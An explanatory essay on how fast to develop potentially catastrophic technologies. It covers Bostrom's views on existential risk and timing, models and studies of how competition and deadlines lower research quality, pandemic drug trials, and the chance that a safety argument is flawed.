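# Speed and care in developing technologies that could cause a catastrophe

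## What the question asks, and how Bostrom has answered it

Some technologies can do harm too great to repair. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, and writers on catastrophic risk usually add engineered pathogens, self-replicating machines and AI systems far more capable than people. Whoever develops such a technology must decide how fast to go. Going fast may let mistakes through, or introduce the technology before the world has a defence against it. But while developers go slowly, people keep dying of illnesses that the technology might have cured, and the world stays exposed to other dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, has written about this trade-off since the early 2000s, and much of the later debate uses his terms.

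### Three senses of speed

People who call research "rushed" may mean any of three things. The work may be hasty, with less checking per result, such as a thinner review or a calculation that nobody repeats. Someone may develop the capability sooner. Or people may use it widely soon after it is developed. These don't always occur together. A rich laboratory can develop a capability early and still check its work more than a poor one, and a developer who spent decades building something can release it in a week.

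The three speeds differed for the atomic bomb. As Bostrom retells the story in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. The United States tested a bomb very early, in July 1945, in large part because it feared a German one. Yet the work was not hasty on at least one question. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, suggested that a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, who headed the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not. Deployment, in contrast, took about three weeks from the first test to the bombing of Hiroshima, although Szilard had argued for a demonstration over an unpopulated area.

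The remedies also differ. More checking catches errors, but it doesn't help a world that is unprepared for a device that works as intended. Holding back a finished technology gives its owner time to test it, but also lets a rival catch up.

This differs from an ordinary management problem because people could not learn from the worst outcome. Engineers make bridges and aircraft safer by studying past failures, which works only if someone survives to correct the error. Bostrom (2002) concluded in *Existential Risks* that nobody can handle the worst dangers by waiting to see what happens and limiting the damage afterwards. He added that human institutions and habits of fear developed in response to recurring disasters, such as epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents like Chernobyl, so there is little reason to expect them to work on a disaster that has never happened.

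Bostrom calls this class of danger existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover. The definition does include a future in which people survive but never develop any further, which he listed as "technological arrest". A permanent halt to technology therefore cannot serve as the safe baseline for judging riskier options.

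He also judges a risk by what people know at the time. The first atomic test could never have ignited the atmosphere, but he still counts it as an existential risk because the scientists had to act on their best estimate and some doubt remained. Ten more years of study would have changed only how sure anyone could be about the outcome, which is often all that careful work can achieve before a first trial.

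### Risks that grow with waiting and risks that do not

A state risk is a danger that accumulates while the world stays in a given condition, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war while large arsenals exist. A step risk is the danger of making a particular transition, such as launching a new technology for the first time. Delay increases the total state risk but does not, by itself, change the step risk.

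Suppose a state risk has a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, meaning that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe if it has not happened yet. Over ten years, the chance of catastrophe is about 1 percent. Suppose also that launching a new technology carries a 10 percent step risk, which does not fall with time unless somebody works to lower it, and that a successful launch would end the state risk. Launching today gives humanity a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Waiting ten years and halving the step risk gives about 94 percent. Waiting ten years improves the odds as long as preparation brings the step risk below about 9.1 percent.

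If the state risk is 1 percent a year, the answer reverses. Waiting ten years then carries a 9.6 percent chance of catastrophe, so even if the wait halves the step risk, the overall chance of survival is about 86 percent, which is lower than with an immediate launch. Waiting would be only slightly better than launching immediately even if it removed the step risk entirely.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that the new technology would end the state risk. If it would not, the world runs that risk for the same ten years either way, so the risk does not affect the comparison. Anyone who argues for hurrying because of other dangers has to show that the technology would reduce them.

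These sums count only whether humanity survives, not how many people die during the wait. Moral philosophers disagree about how much those deaths matter compared with lives that have not begun. On the person-affecting view, we should judge a choice by its effects on people who already exist. On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, including people who will exist only if we choose one way. Extinction is terrible on both views, but someone who holds the impersonal view also counts the loss of every later generation. They will therefore accept a long delay for a small gain in safety, because a decade is little compared with the whole future. Someone who holds the person-affecting view has to consider that an 85-year-old would probably die during a ten-year delay.

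The argument is mostly about dates because of the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom stated in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It says that if scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Anyone who accepts this asks when a dangerous technology will exist, and in what order relative to others, rather than whether it will. But the conjecture is conditional, and it sets no limit on how long "eventually" might be. Paper lanterns rose on hot air many centuries before anyone went up in a balloon in 1783, and it is hard to name a missing ingredient that explains the whole gap. If useful inventions can be feasible for that long before anyone makes them, perhaps people can also hold a dangerous one back for a while, though an invention that nobody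 thought of is weak evidence about one that several governments want.

### Bostrom's positions from 2002 to 2026

In *Existential Risks* Bostrom thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 percent. He proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. He argued that somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial value, and that a single failure is enough to defeat a ban on something like a self-replicating destructive machine, but that people can still influence how fast technologies are developed and in what order.

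Although Bostrom is known for urging caution, he put superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in practically every intellectual field, among the technologies to speed up. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the period in which destructive nanotechnology existed without a defence. This argument assumes that the step risk of AI is the same whenever superintelligence arrives. If ten more years of preparation would reduce that risk, it no longer follows that we should get there early.

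A year later, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) took an impersonal view. It argued that each year of delay in reaching very advanced technology prevents an enormous number of possible happy lives from being lived. Yet he concluded that standard utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the two kinds of risk directly and judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low next to the step risk of creating it. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, this was a large part of why he found fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. The notes also record an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the Great Filter, the supposed obstacle that would explain why we see no civilisations from elsewhere. If the obstacle lies ahead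 of us, it may be a danger unrelated to AI, and the state risks would then be larger than Bostrom estimated. Nobody has a good way to measure this, and as the arithmetic above shows, a tenfold change in the yearly figure can be enough to reverse the advice. But the same chapter already noted that speed is attractive on the person-affecting view, because most people alive now will be dead within a century and advanced technology might save some of them.

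*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is about technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and the hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one. He calls its truth an open question. He sets the threshold for disaster below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. He dismisses giving up technological development altogether as unrealistic and, if anyone managed it, an existential catastrophe in its own right. But he holds that the timing of each technology matters even if every possible technology is bound to arrive. He thinks protective technologies should come before the destructive ones they protect against or, failing that, soon after.

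Bostrom has little faith in caution on its own. In one thought experiment, careful calculation shows a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and settling the question would take ten more years. The leaders of the Manhattan Project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that a 1 percent risk would not stop Hitler. Because one developer's caution achieves little if careless developers are close behind, most of his proposals in the paper concern policing and global governance, with slower research as a way to gain a little time.

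Bostrom's newest statement, the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), has a very different tone. He compares developing AI to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether and when to have, and he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but might die on any day of waiting. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that a successful superintelligence might end most of the causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and he replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He then works through a series of models in which even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting and the best delay is usually modest.

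Bostrom summarizes his answer as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause briefly before using it at full scale. In the terms used here, that is early arrival without quick deployment. He places the pause late because he expects researchers to learn most about a system's safety once they can test the actual system. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

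Bostrom addressed different questions in his 2003 and 2026 papers, and the later paper does not retract the main point of the earlier one. In 2003 he asked mainly what a utilitarian who counts all possible future people should want. In 2026 he asks what is best for people already alive, and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work. He still cites his earlier result that very long delays can in theory be best on the impersonal view if they lower existential risk, and he withdraws none of it. He had already made the case for speed on behalf of existing people in 2014.

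The comparison with surgery depends on whether the patient is each living person or humanity as a continuing line of generations. Each living person resembles the heart patient, because each will die if nothing changes. Humanity need not die on anything like the same schedule, because new people replace those who die. For a reader who cares about humanity's continuation as well as the people now alive, the surgery may be able to wait much longer.

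Some of Bostrom's conclusions have changed. In 2002 he wanted superintelligence early because it would help against other dangers. By 2014 he thought those dangers were small enough, compared with the danger of AI itself, that faster hardware was unwelcome. In 2026 he says the background level of existential risk is likely to rise as other powerful technologies appear, which partly reverses his 2014 judgement, although his argument now rests mostly on deaths from age and disease. The separation between reaching a capability and deploying it is more important to the 2026 paper than to any of the earlier works described here. A person who holds the impersonal view could adopt it too, since it rests on a claim about when safety research is most productive. But the two moral views can differ by decades on how long the pause before deployment should last.

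## How haste produces errors in research

People who stop gathering evidence early are wrong more often, which is the most familiar objection to hasty research. A small model shows how quickly errors increase as people check less, and studies of scientists, drug regulators and doctors show what makes people check too little.

### Speed against accuracy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a drug is safe. She keeps a running score that starts at zero. Signs of safety raise the score, and signs of harm lower it. Each observation is noisy, so the score wanders, but on average it drifts towards the right answer. She declares the drug safe if the score climbs to a threshold a, and harmful if it falls to −a. Psychologists call this the drift-diffusion model and use it to explain quick decisions. Statisticians use similar rules to decide when a clinical trial can stop.

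The drift v is the average distance the score moves towards the truth per unit of time, and the noise s measures how much it wanders. The chance of a wrong verdict, and the average time to reach any verdict, are then:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the mean time for a cautious researcher is close to a/v. If v = s = 1 and time is measured in months, a researcher with a threshold of 1 needs 0.76 months on average and is wrong 11.9 percent of the time. Raising the threshold to 2 lengthens the work to 1.93 months and cuts the error rate to 1.8 percent.

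How cautious she should be depends on how much damage a mistake does. Suppose a wrong verdict does as much damage as L months of delay, and she wants to minimize the mean time plus L times the error rate. With v = s = 1, the best threshold, a, satisfies L = sinh(2a) + 2a, where sinh grows exponentially.

| Threshold a | Mean time (months) | Error rate | Cost of an error, in months of delay, at which this threshold is best |
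|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 11.9% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% | 31 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.25% | 208 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.03% | 1,498 |

Extra checking has diminishing returns. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 removes about ten errors in every hundred verdicts, the next step removes between one and two, and the step after that removes about one in every five hundred verdicts. Each step takes roughly a month. The last month may be worthwhile if the errors it prevents would do serious harm, but it plainly isn't if they would do little.

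In the model, each month of checking divides the remaining error rate by about seven. An error that would do ten times as much harm therefore justifies only a little over one more month of work, and one that would do a thousand times as much justifies about three and a half more months. High stakes always justify more care, but they justify a very long delay only if evidence arrives slowly or further checks stop helping.

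The researcher can also finish sooner by increasing the drift, without lowering her threshold. Better instruments, more staff or a larger group of patients all yield more evidence per month. If she keeps the threshold at 2 and doubles the drift, the mean time falls from 1.93 months to 1.00 and the error rate from 1.8 percent to 0.03 percent. A quick result is therefore weak evidence of careless work until we know how the researchers saved time.

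### Why competition lowers the threshold

Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery by publishing it first. A scientist with no rivals loses only time by running another check, but one with a rival also risks losing the discovery. Much of the harm from her errors falls on other people, who build on the wrong result. So the amount of checking that is best for her career is less than the amount that would be best for science.

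Catherine Bobtcheff, Jérôme Bolte and Thomas Mariotti formalised this in 2017 in *Researcher's Dilemma*. In their model an idea improves as its owner develops it, but another researcher may publish first, and the first to publish takes everything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, extended the model by letting researchers choose which projects to enter and by giving the loser some credit. A scientist in their version picks the time m that she spends on a project to maximise:

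e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πθ₁ + (1 − π)θ₂]

Here P is the project's promise, the credit a perfect answer would bring. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but more and more slowly. The first term discounts later credit at a rate r. The bracket is her expected share of the credit. She gets θ₁ if she finishes first and θ₂ if she finishes second, and π is her chance of finishing first. That chance falls as m grows, so she stops earlier than she would alone. She stops earlier still when the winner's share is much larger than the loser's, when rivals tend to start at about the same time, or when she is likely to have a rival.

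A project's promise multiplies the whole expression, so it has no direct effect on the best m. A scientist with no rivals would spend as long on a minor project as on a major one. But promising projects attract more competitors, which makes everyone hurry. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their least careful work on the questions they consider most important.

Losing a race to publish first carries a penalty, though a smaller one than the winner-take-all models assume. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that losing teams received 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals.

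Competition to publish can lower research standards even if every scientist sincerely believes in the methods she learned. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models laboratories that compete on their number of publications. In the model, more effort leads to fewer false positives but also fewer publications. The laboratories that publish most leave the most successors, who copy their methods, so careless methods can spread. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) presents a related model that rewards scientists for publishing first. The simulated scientists evolved towards smaller samples and less reliable findings.

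The damage in that second model was smaller when each study took more to set up, presumably because a scientist then gains less from running many small ones. It was also smaller when the runner-up received more credit. Some journals, including *eLife* and *PLOS Biology*, already offer such credit through scoop protection, a promise to consider a paper even if someone else has just published the same finding with them.

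However, the sociologist Robert Merton thought that rewarding scientists for being first to a discovery encouraged them to work hard on important problems and share what they found. In the drift-diffusion model, competition might lower the threshold (the evidence required before deciding), but it might also raise the drift (the rate at which evidence accumulates) by making people work harder. If the drift rose enough, a race could produce answers both sooner and more reliably.

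### A laboratory test

Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, designed an experiment to separate the two effects. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data from 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student had to guess whether most of the 25 tiles in a grid were yellow or blue. Every tile was black until the student clicked it to reveal its colour. The true split was 17 to 8, 15 to 10 or 13 to 12. A correct guess earned 15 cents, and a wrong one cost 15 cents.

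Students could guess whenever they liked and then move on to the next grid, so each extra click improved their accuracy but took time. According to the paper, someone who has turned over six yellow tiles and one blue one and guesses yellow will be right about 88 percent of the time.

One part of the design tested competition. Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others played against the recorded performance of an earlier student who had faced no competitor, and they earned nothing on a grid if that student had guessed it correctly in less time. The other part tested effort. One group could click a tile every second, while another had to solve an arithmetic problem before each click, so they could gather evidence faster by working faster.

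Among students who could click once a second, those with a competitor revealed 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95 percent interval 2.4 to 5.0), and their chance of a correct guess was 7 percentage points lower (3 to 11). Among students who had to do arithmetic, those with a competitor revealed 3.1 fewer tiles, and their chance of a correct guess was again 7 points lower. Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that students with a competitor solved the arithmetic problems any faster. The estimated difference was 0.02 seconds per problem, but the interval included differences of more than a third of a second in either direction.

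So the students responded to competition by lowering their threshold, without measurably raising their drift. That may be partly because guessing early is less tiring than doing sums quickly. Earlier experiments that gave people only one way to win found that competition increased effort. Competition might therefore bring more of the benefit Merton had in mind to a field where nobody can succeed with too little evidence.

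A second experiment found an effect in the same direction. In *Decisions from experience*, Frey (2020) had 277 people sample options before choosing among them. People who searched alone took 14 samples, and people under competitive pressure took 4, whether or not a short search was likely to mislead them. Frey points out that such a short search may still be efficient for the searcher. Likewise, the students in the tile game did not clearly earn less per minute, even though they got more grids wrong.

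Neither game can show how much competition harms science. In the tile game, a wrong guess did not affect the next grid, but a chemist who misidentifies a compound may waste a year building on the mistake. Tiokhin and Derex suspect that people would be more careful if later problems depended on earlier answers. The competing players in their experiment also played against someone who had felt no pressure, and two rivals who each expect the other to hurry might behave differently.

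### Protein structures

Hill and Stein tested their model on research in structural biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what the protein does or to design a drug that binds to it. The usual method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. A scientist who spends longer adjusting the temperature and acidity may grow a better crystal, and one who spends longer refining the atomic model may get a better fit. The scientist decides when the result is good enough to deposit in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

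The Protein Data Bank has technical measures of the quality of scientists' work, which its own software calculates or checks. Most studies of scientific quality can't separate how well somebody did the work from how interesting the topic is, because citations reflect both. Hill and Stein combined three of the Protein Data Bank's measures into one index: the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, the fit between the model and a portion of the data that the scientist had set aside, and the share of the protein's backbone with implausible bond angles.

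Hill and Stein measured each structure's promise by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only facts available before anyone had solved it, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about the protein. These predictions explained about 18 percent of the variation in actual citation rank, so they are a rough guide. Hill and Stein measured speed as the time between the X-ray session and the deposit. This leaves out the months a scientist spends growing crystals, so they put less weight on their results about time than on those about quality.

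The main sample in Hill and Stein's study held the first solved structures of 20,434 proteins. Most came from university and industry laboratories, and among these Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. The promising ones were 3.8 percentage points more likely to attract a visible race between two teams, against a base rate of about 6 percent. Scientists finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner than the unpromising ones, which typically took 1.8 years, but the promising structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

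Larger proteins are harder to solve, but when Hill and Stein controlled for size, the quality gap shrank by only about a tenth. This is evidence against the explanation that promising proteins are simply harder. The gap also remained, at roughly 0.5 standard deviations, between projects from the same laboratory head, so it is not simply the result of careless scientists choosing promising proteins. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was too uncertain to count as a finding.

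A better test uses structural-genomics groups, whose scientists have less reason to race. These publicly funded teams aim to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins for others to use. Only 19 percent of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with 83 percent for other laboratories. If promising proteins are simply harder to solve, the quality of these groups' work should fall as steeply as everyone else's as proteins become more promising.

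Among structural-genomics scientists, quality fell much less steeply as a protein's promise rose, and they spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on others. Their work on unpromising proteins was as good as that of other scientists, and a gap appeared only as promise increased. From the difference between the two slopes, Hill and Stein estimate that competition lowers the quality of high-promise structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by about four months. They consider this estimate conservative because structural-genomics scientists probably care a little about priority too.

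They were also much faster overall, averaging 0.6 years from X-ray session to deposit, compared with 1.7 years elsewhere. This was partly because they seldom stopped to write an article and their proteins were somewhat simpler. Still, they did better work than the slower groups on promising proteins, so a short project is not necessarily rushed.

Hill and Stein found that protein structures solved in a visible race took less time but were not measurably lower in quality, which weakens the evidence that haste produces errors. They argue that a visible race is a poor measure of the competition scientists feared while they worked. This is plausible, because a scientist can hurry to beat a rival who doesn't exist. They therefore compared human proteins with similar proteins from other species, which attract less competition. This comparison showed a large effect on quality, but it assumes that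 the structures of human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Hill and Stein checked that human proteins are not more complex, which addresses the most worrying alternative explanation but not every one.

A survey experiment by Hill and Stein adds some support. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them, at random, that another team was very probably working on the same thing. Those respondents planned to spend 11 months on it, about a third less than the 17 months planned by people who thought they were alone. They also planned slightly fewer checks, with an average drop of 3.4 percent on a six-item list and drops of 5 to 10 percent for repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. Results from more than 8,000 researchers in other fields mostly pointed the same way. These answers are self-reported, and scientists may underreport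 the corners they would cut.

The lost quality often did not matter for understanding roughly what a protein does, but it mattered more for designing drugs. A common rule of thumb in drug design sets minimum standards for detail and for fit. Of the structures from ordinary laboratories, 35 percent failed the standard for detail and 45 percent failed the standard for fit. Drug developers also used structures that fell short less often.

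Other scientists repaired most of the damage. Hill and Stein found that the best version of each protein deposited later closed about three quarters of the gap between the original quality and what structural-genomics scientists would have achieved. The repairs were expensive because a better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment. In their example, a careful scientist takes a year to reach a given level of detail. If she rushes and publishes a coarser structure after six months, the next scientist still needs a full year to reach that level, so the two together spend a year and a half. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that such repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion in total since 1971.

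That sum is a fair measure of what haste costs in ordinary science. It is large, but it could be paid later, because a poor structure does no harm while it sits unimproved in the archive.

### Drug reviews with a deadline

Errors in medicine can kill people before anyone corrects them. In 1992 the United States passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the agency aims to finish its reviews by set dates. Under a deadline, unlike in a race with a rival, reviewers are supposed to decide by a certain day, however much doubt remains.

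Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn examined the effect of FDA review deadlines in their 2008 paper *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more problems later. In the original figures, the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for these drugs as for drugs approved at other times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The interval is so wide because the estimate rested on very few withdrawals. FDA staff then disputed the underlying data and the journal published a correction, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

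The pattern itself has held up better. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Their data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines interfered with discussion late in the review.

In *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008), Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang studied reports of serious adverse reactions. After accounting for other differences between drugs, they found no evidence that the 1992 law or faster reviews had increased these reactions. Mary Olson used similar evidence in *The Risk We Bear* (2008) but found that drugs with faster reviews did have more serious reactions. Such reports are weak evidence on this question because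 doctors submit them voluntarily, and the number depends on how many people take a drug and how much attention it gets.

The two sides were partly measuring different things, so both findings could be true. Grabowski and Wang asked whether shorter reviews are more dangerous on average, while Carpenter and his colleagues studied decisions that reviewers made as time ran out. A drug approved just before its deadline has often had a longer review than one approved early. The fees paid for more reviewers, which lets the agency examine evidence faster without accepting less of it, but the deadline may have made reviewers decide a few cases before they had finished debating them.

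The deadline studies also have a selection problem. Easy cases finish early, while drugs with ambiguous evidence take longer and are still under review when the deadline comes. Some of those drugs would have caused problems after any review of practical length, so part of the excess risk near the deadline may come from the drugs rather than the hurry. The evidence is good enough to make a regulator wary of fixed dates for difficult decisions, but it doesn't show that reviews in general were too fast. It also leaves out the benefits to patients who gained earlier access, which should be weighed against the harms.

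### Fast trials during the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic gave doctors the strongest possible reason to hurry, and they did so in two very different ways.

In March 2020 Philippe Gautret, Didier Raoult and colleagues in Marseille published a study of hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. The study compared 20 treated patients with 16 others, but did not assign them at random. The researchers excluded six more treated patients from the analysis because their treatment had ended early. Three of the six had gone into intensive care and one had died. The journal accepted the paper within about a day. Later that month the FDA authorised emergency use of the drug in hospitals, and doctors around the world prescribed it. The publisher retracted the paper in 2024.

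RECOVERY, a British trial led from the University of Oxford, enrolled its first patient in the same month. Its organisers randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several treatments or usual care. They kept the paperwork short and counted deaths within 28 days, which they could find in existing health records. More than 170 hospitals joined. In early June the organisers announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. Of the patients who received it, 27 percent had died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those who had usual care. The FDA withdrew its authorisation of the drug ten days later.

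That same month RECOVERY showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saves lives. Of the 2,104 patients who received it, 22.9 percent died within 28 days, compared with 25.7 percent of the 4,321 who did not. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3 and 41.4 percent. The drug did not help patients who needed no oxygen, and it may have harmed them.

A small study could not have detected this. With 20 patients in one group and 16 in the other, chance alone would typically shift the difference in death rates by about 15 percentage points, enough to hide a true difference of 2.8 points. In RECOVERY, chance would typically shift it by a little over 1 point. Yet RECOVERY's reliable answer on hydroxychloroquine came only about eleven weeks after the earlier, unreliable one.

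Few researchers worked this way. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the FDA reviewed the world's trials of COVID-19 treatments in 2021 and judged that only about 5 percent of the trial arms were both randomised and large enough to give a useful answer. Thousands of doctors had started their own small studies, which split up the available patients. In the model's terms, pooling patients in RECOVERY raised the drift, while the doctors who ran small trials accepted a low threshold.

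So the usual contrast between fast research and good research is too simple. But RECOVERY depended on advantages that a new technology may lack. Britain had a national health service with linked records. The first treatments were mostly drugs that doctors already knew well, so the trial itself exposed patients to modest and familiar risks. And the outcome was plain within four weeks. (Vaccine developers faced a harder version of the problem, since they were giving a new product to healthy people.)

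### From ordinary errors to catastrophes

In each case described so far, someone could eventually count the mistakes. Tiokhin and Derex knew the colours of the hidden tiles, later biologists produced better structures, and RECOVERY's organisers counted deaths. That is how we know that pressure makes people accept weaker evidence. These cases give us good reason to expect the same of people who work on dangerous technologies, so engineers who hurry will probably overlook more faults.

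It is much harder to say how many of those faults would lead to a catastrophe. A fall of 0.4 standard deviations in the quality of protein structures does not correspond to any particular rise in the chance of a disaster. Most laboratory errors are harmless, and in a dangerous field, people who would die in an accident have a reason to be careful that a crystallographer lacks. Races between developers of a dangerous technology may still outweigh that reason, but we can't learn how often from studies of academic publishing.

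The drift-diffusion model also assumes that evidence always drifts towards the truth, so enough checking will bring the risk as low as anyone wants. This assumption matters more as the acceptable error rate falls. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that the researchers have misunderstood the problem in a way that affects all their checks, in which case they will reach the wrong answer however long they continue. The overall error rate is then 2.8 percent with a threshold of 2, 1.2 percent with a threshold of 3, and about 1.03 percent with a threshold of 4. More work of the same kind cannot bring it below 1 percent.

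In most research, a small chance that the researchers share a misunderstanding hardly matters, because other errors are far more common. In an experiment that could kill everyone, a 1 percent chance of such a misunderstanding would be most of the danger. More time would then help only if the researchers used it to approach the problem differently, for instance by asking people who use other methods to challenge their reasoning.

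## When an error cannot be undone

Most research errors do limited harm because someone notices them before anyone relies on them, they affect few people, or others repair the damage, as later biologists repaired most of the poor protein structures. An error becomes a catastrophe only when nobody detects it in time, its effects are very large in scale, and nobody can reverse them.

Developers who rush are less likely to detect an error, and fast deployment increases the scale of the harm. If a faulty drug takes two weeks to make anyone ill, a company that sells it in one town will have harmed a few people before doctors notice. A company that ships it nationwide on the first day may have harmed thousands. Whether people can reverse the harm depends much more on the technology than on the pace of the work.

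Speed doesn't cause every failure in a fast project. Sometimes nobody anywhere had the missing knowledge, and a slower team would have made the same mistake a few years later. To blame haste, we need to find a check the developers could have made that would have revealed the problem.

### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

When nobody can safely try out a technology, its developers have to rely on an argument that it is safe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained why the probability at the end of such an argument can mislead. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the Earth. That is the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to run the experiment needs the overall chance, which includes the possibility of a flaw in the argument. If X is the catastrophe and A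 means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe given a sound argument, which is all that the physicists have calculated. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe given a flawed one. In the example that Ord and colleagues use, the argument looks solid, so they put the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so they put the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at only one in a thousand too. The sum is then:

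P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would lower the total by about 0.1 percent, while halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the total. Time is therefore much better spent checking the argument than refining its result.

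This correction matters only when the stated risk is tiny. If the stated risk is 10 percent, the possibility of a flaw adds almost nothing to it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) maintains that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny. If so, the correction would make little difference for AI. It matters a great deal for particle colliders. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. With a figure that small, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

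More than one in a thousand scientific arguments probably contain a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, although lives depend on them. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. An influential safety case for an earlier collider, the RHIC in New York State, needed about 30 steps to reach an estimate of less than two in a billion per year for the risk from one exotic form of matter. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3 percent.

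An obvious objection is that P(X|not A) is a guess. Nobody has data on it, and the overall risk is very sensitive to it. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the overall risk in the example to one in ten thousand. Changing it to one in a million lowers the overall risk to about two in a billion.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* replies to a similar complaint about estimates of the danger from AI. People who manage risks often have to use rough and disputed expert judgements, because they have nothing better and doing nothing is also a choice. Anyone who takes the physicists' estimate of one in a billion at face value is also guessing, because they are treating the risk from a flawed argument as zero.

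Ord and colleagues also ask how low the guessed chance of disaster, given a flaw in the safety case, would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths (the number of possible deaths multiplied by their probability). With 6.5 billion people alive and a one in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They argue that nobody should assume it is lower than that without giving reasons, though they don't claim that it is higher.

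One good reason would be that the disaster was implausible to begin with. Ord and colleagues accept this for everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can name a way that dropping a pencil would destroy the world, so it seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. The guess should be higher when somebody has described a mechanism, even one that later calculations seem to rule out. This leaves much room for disagreement, so the formula is more useful for deciding where to look for danger than for measuring it.

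Whether more time would help depends on the kind of flaw. Ord and colleagues distinguish between the general theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, and the calculation. A second person can catch a mistake in the calculation, such as the mixed-up units that led NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999. Finding a flaw in the model usually takes someone who approaches the problem differently. A flaw in the theory may be impossible for anyone to find at the time. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Rechecking his work would not have revealed the error, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.

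### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

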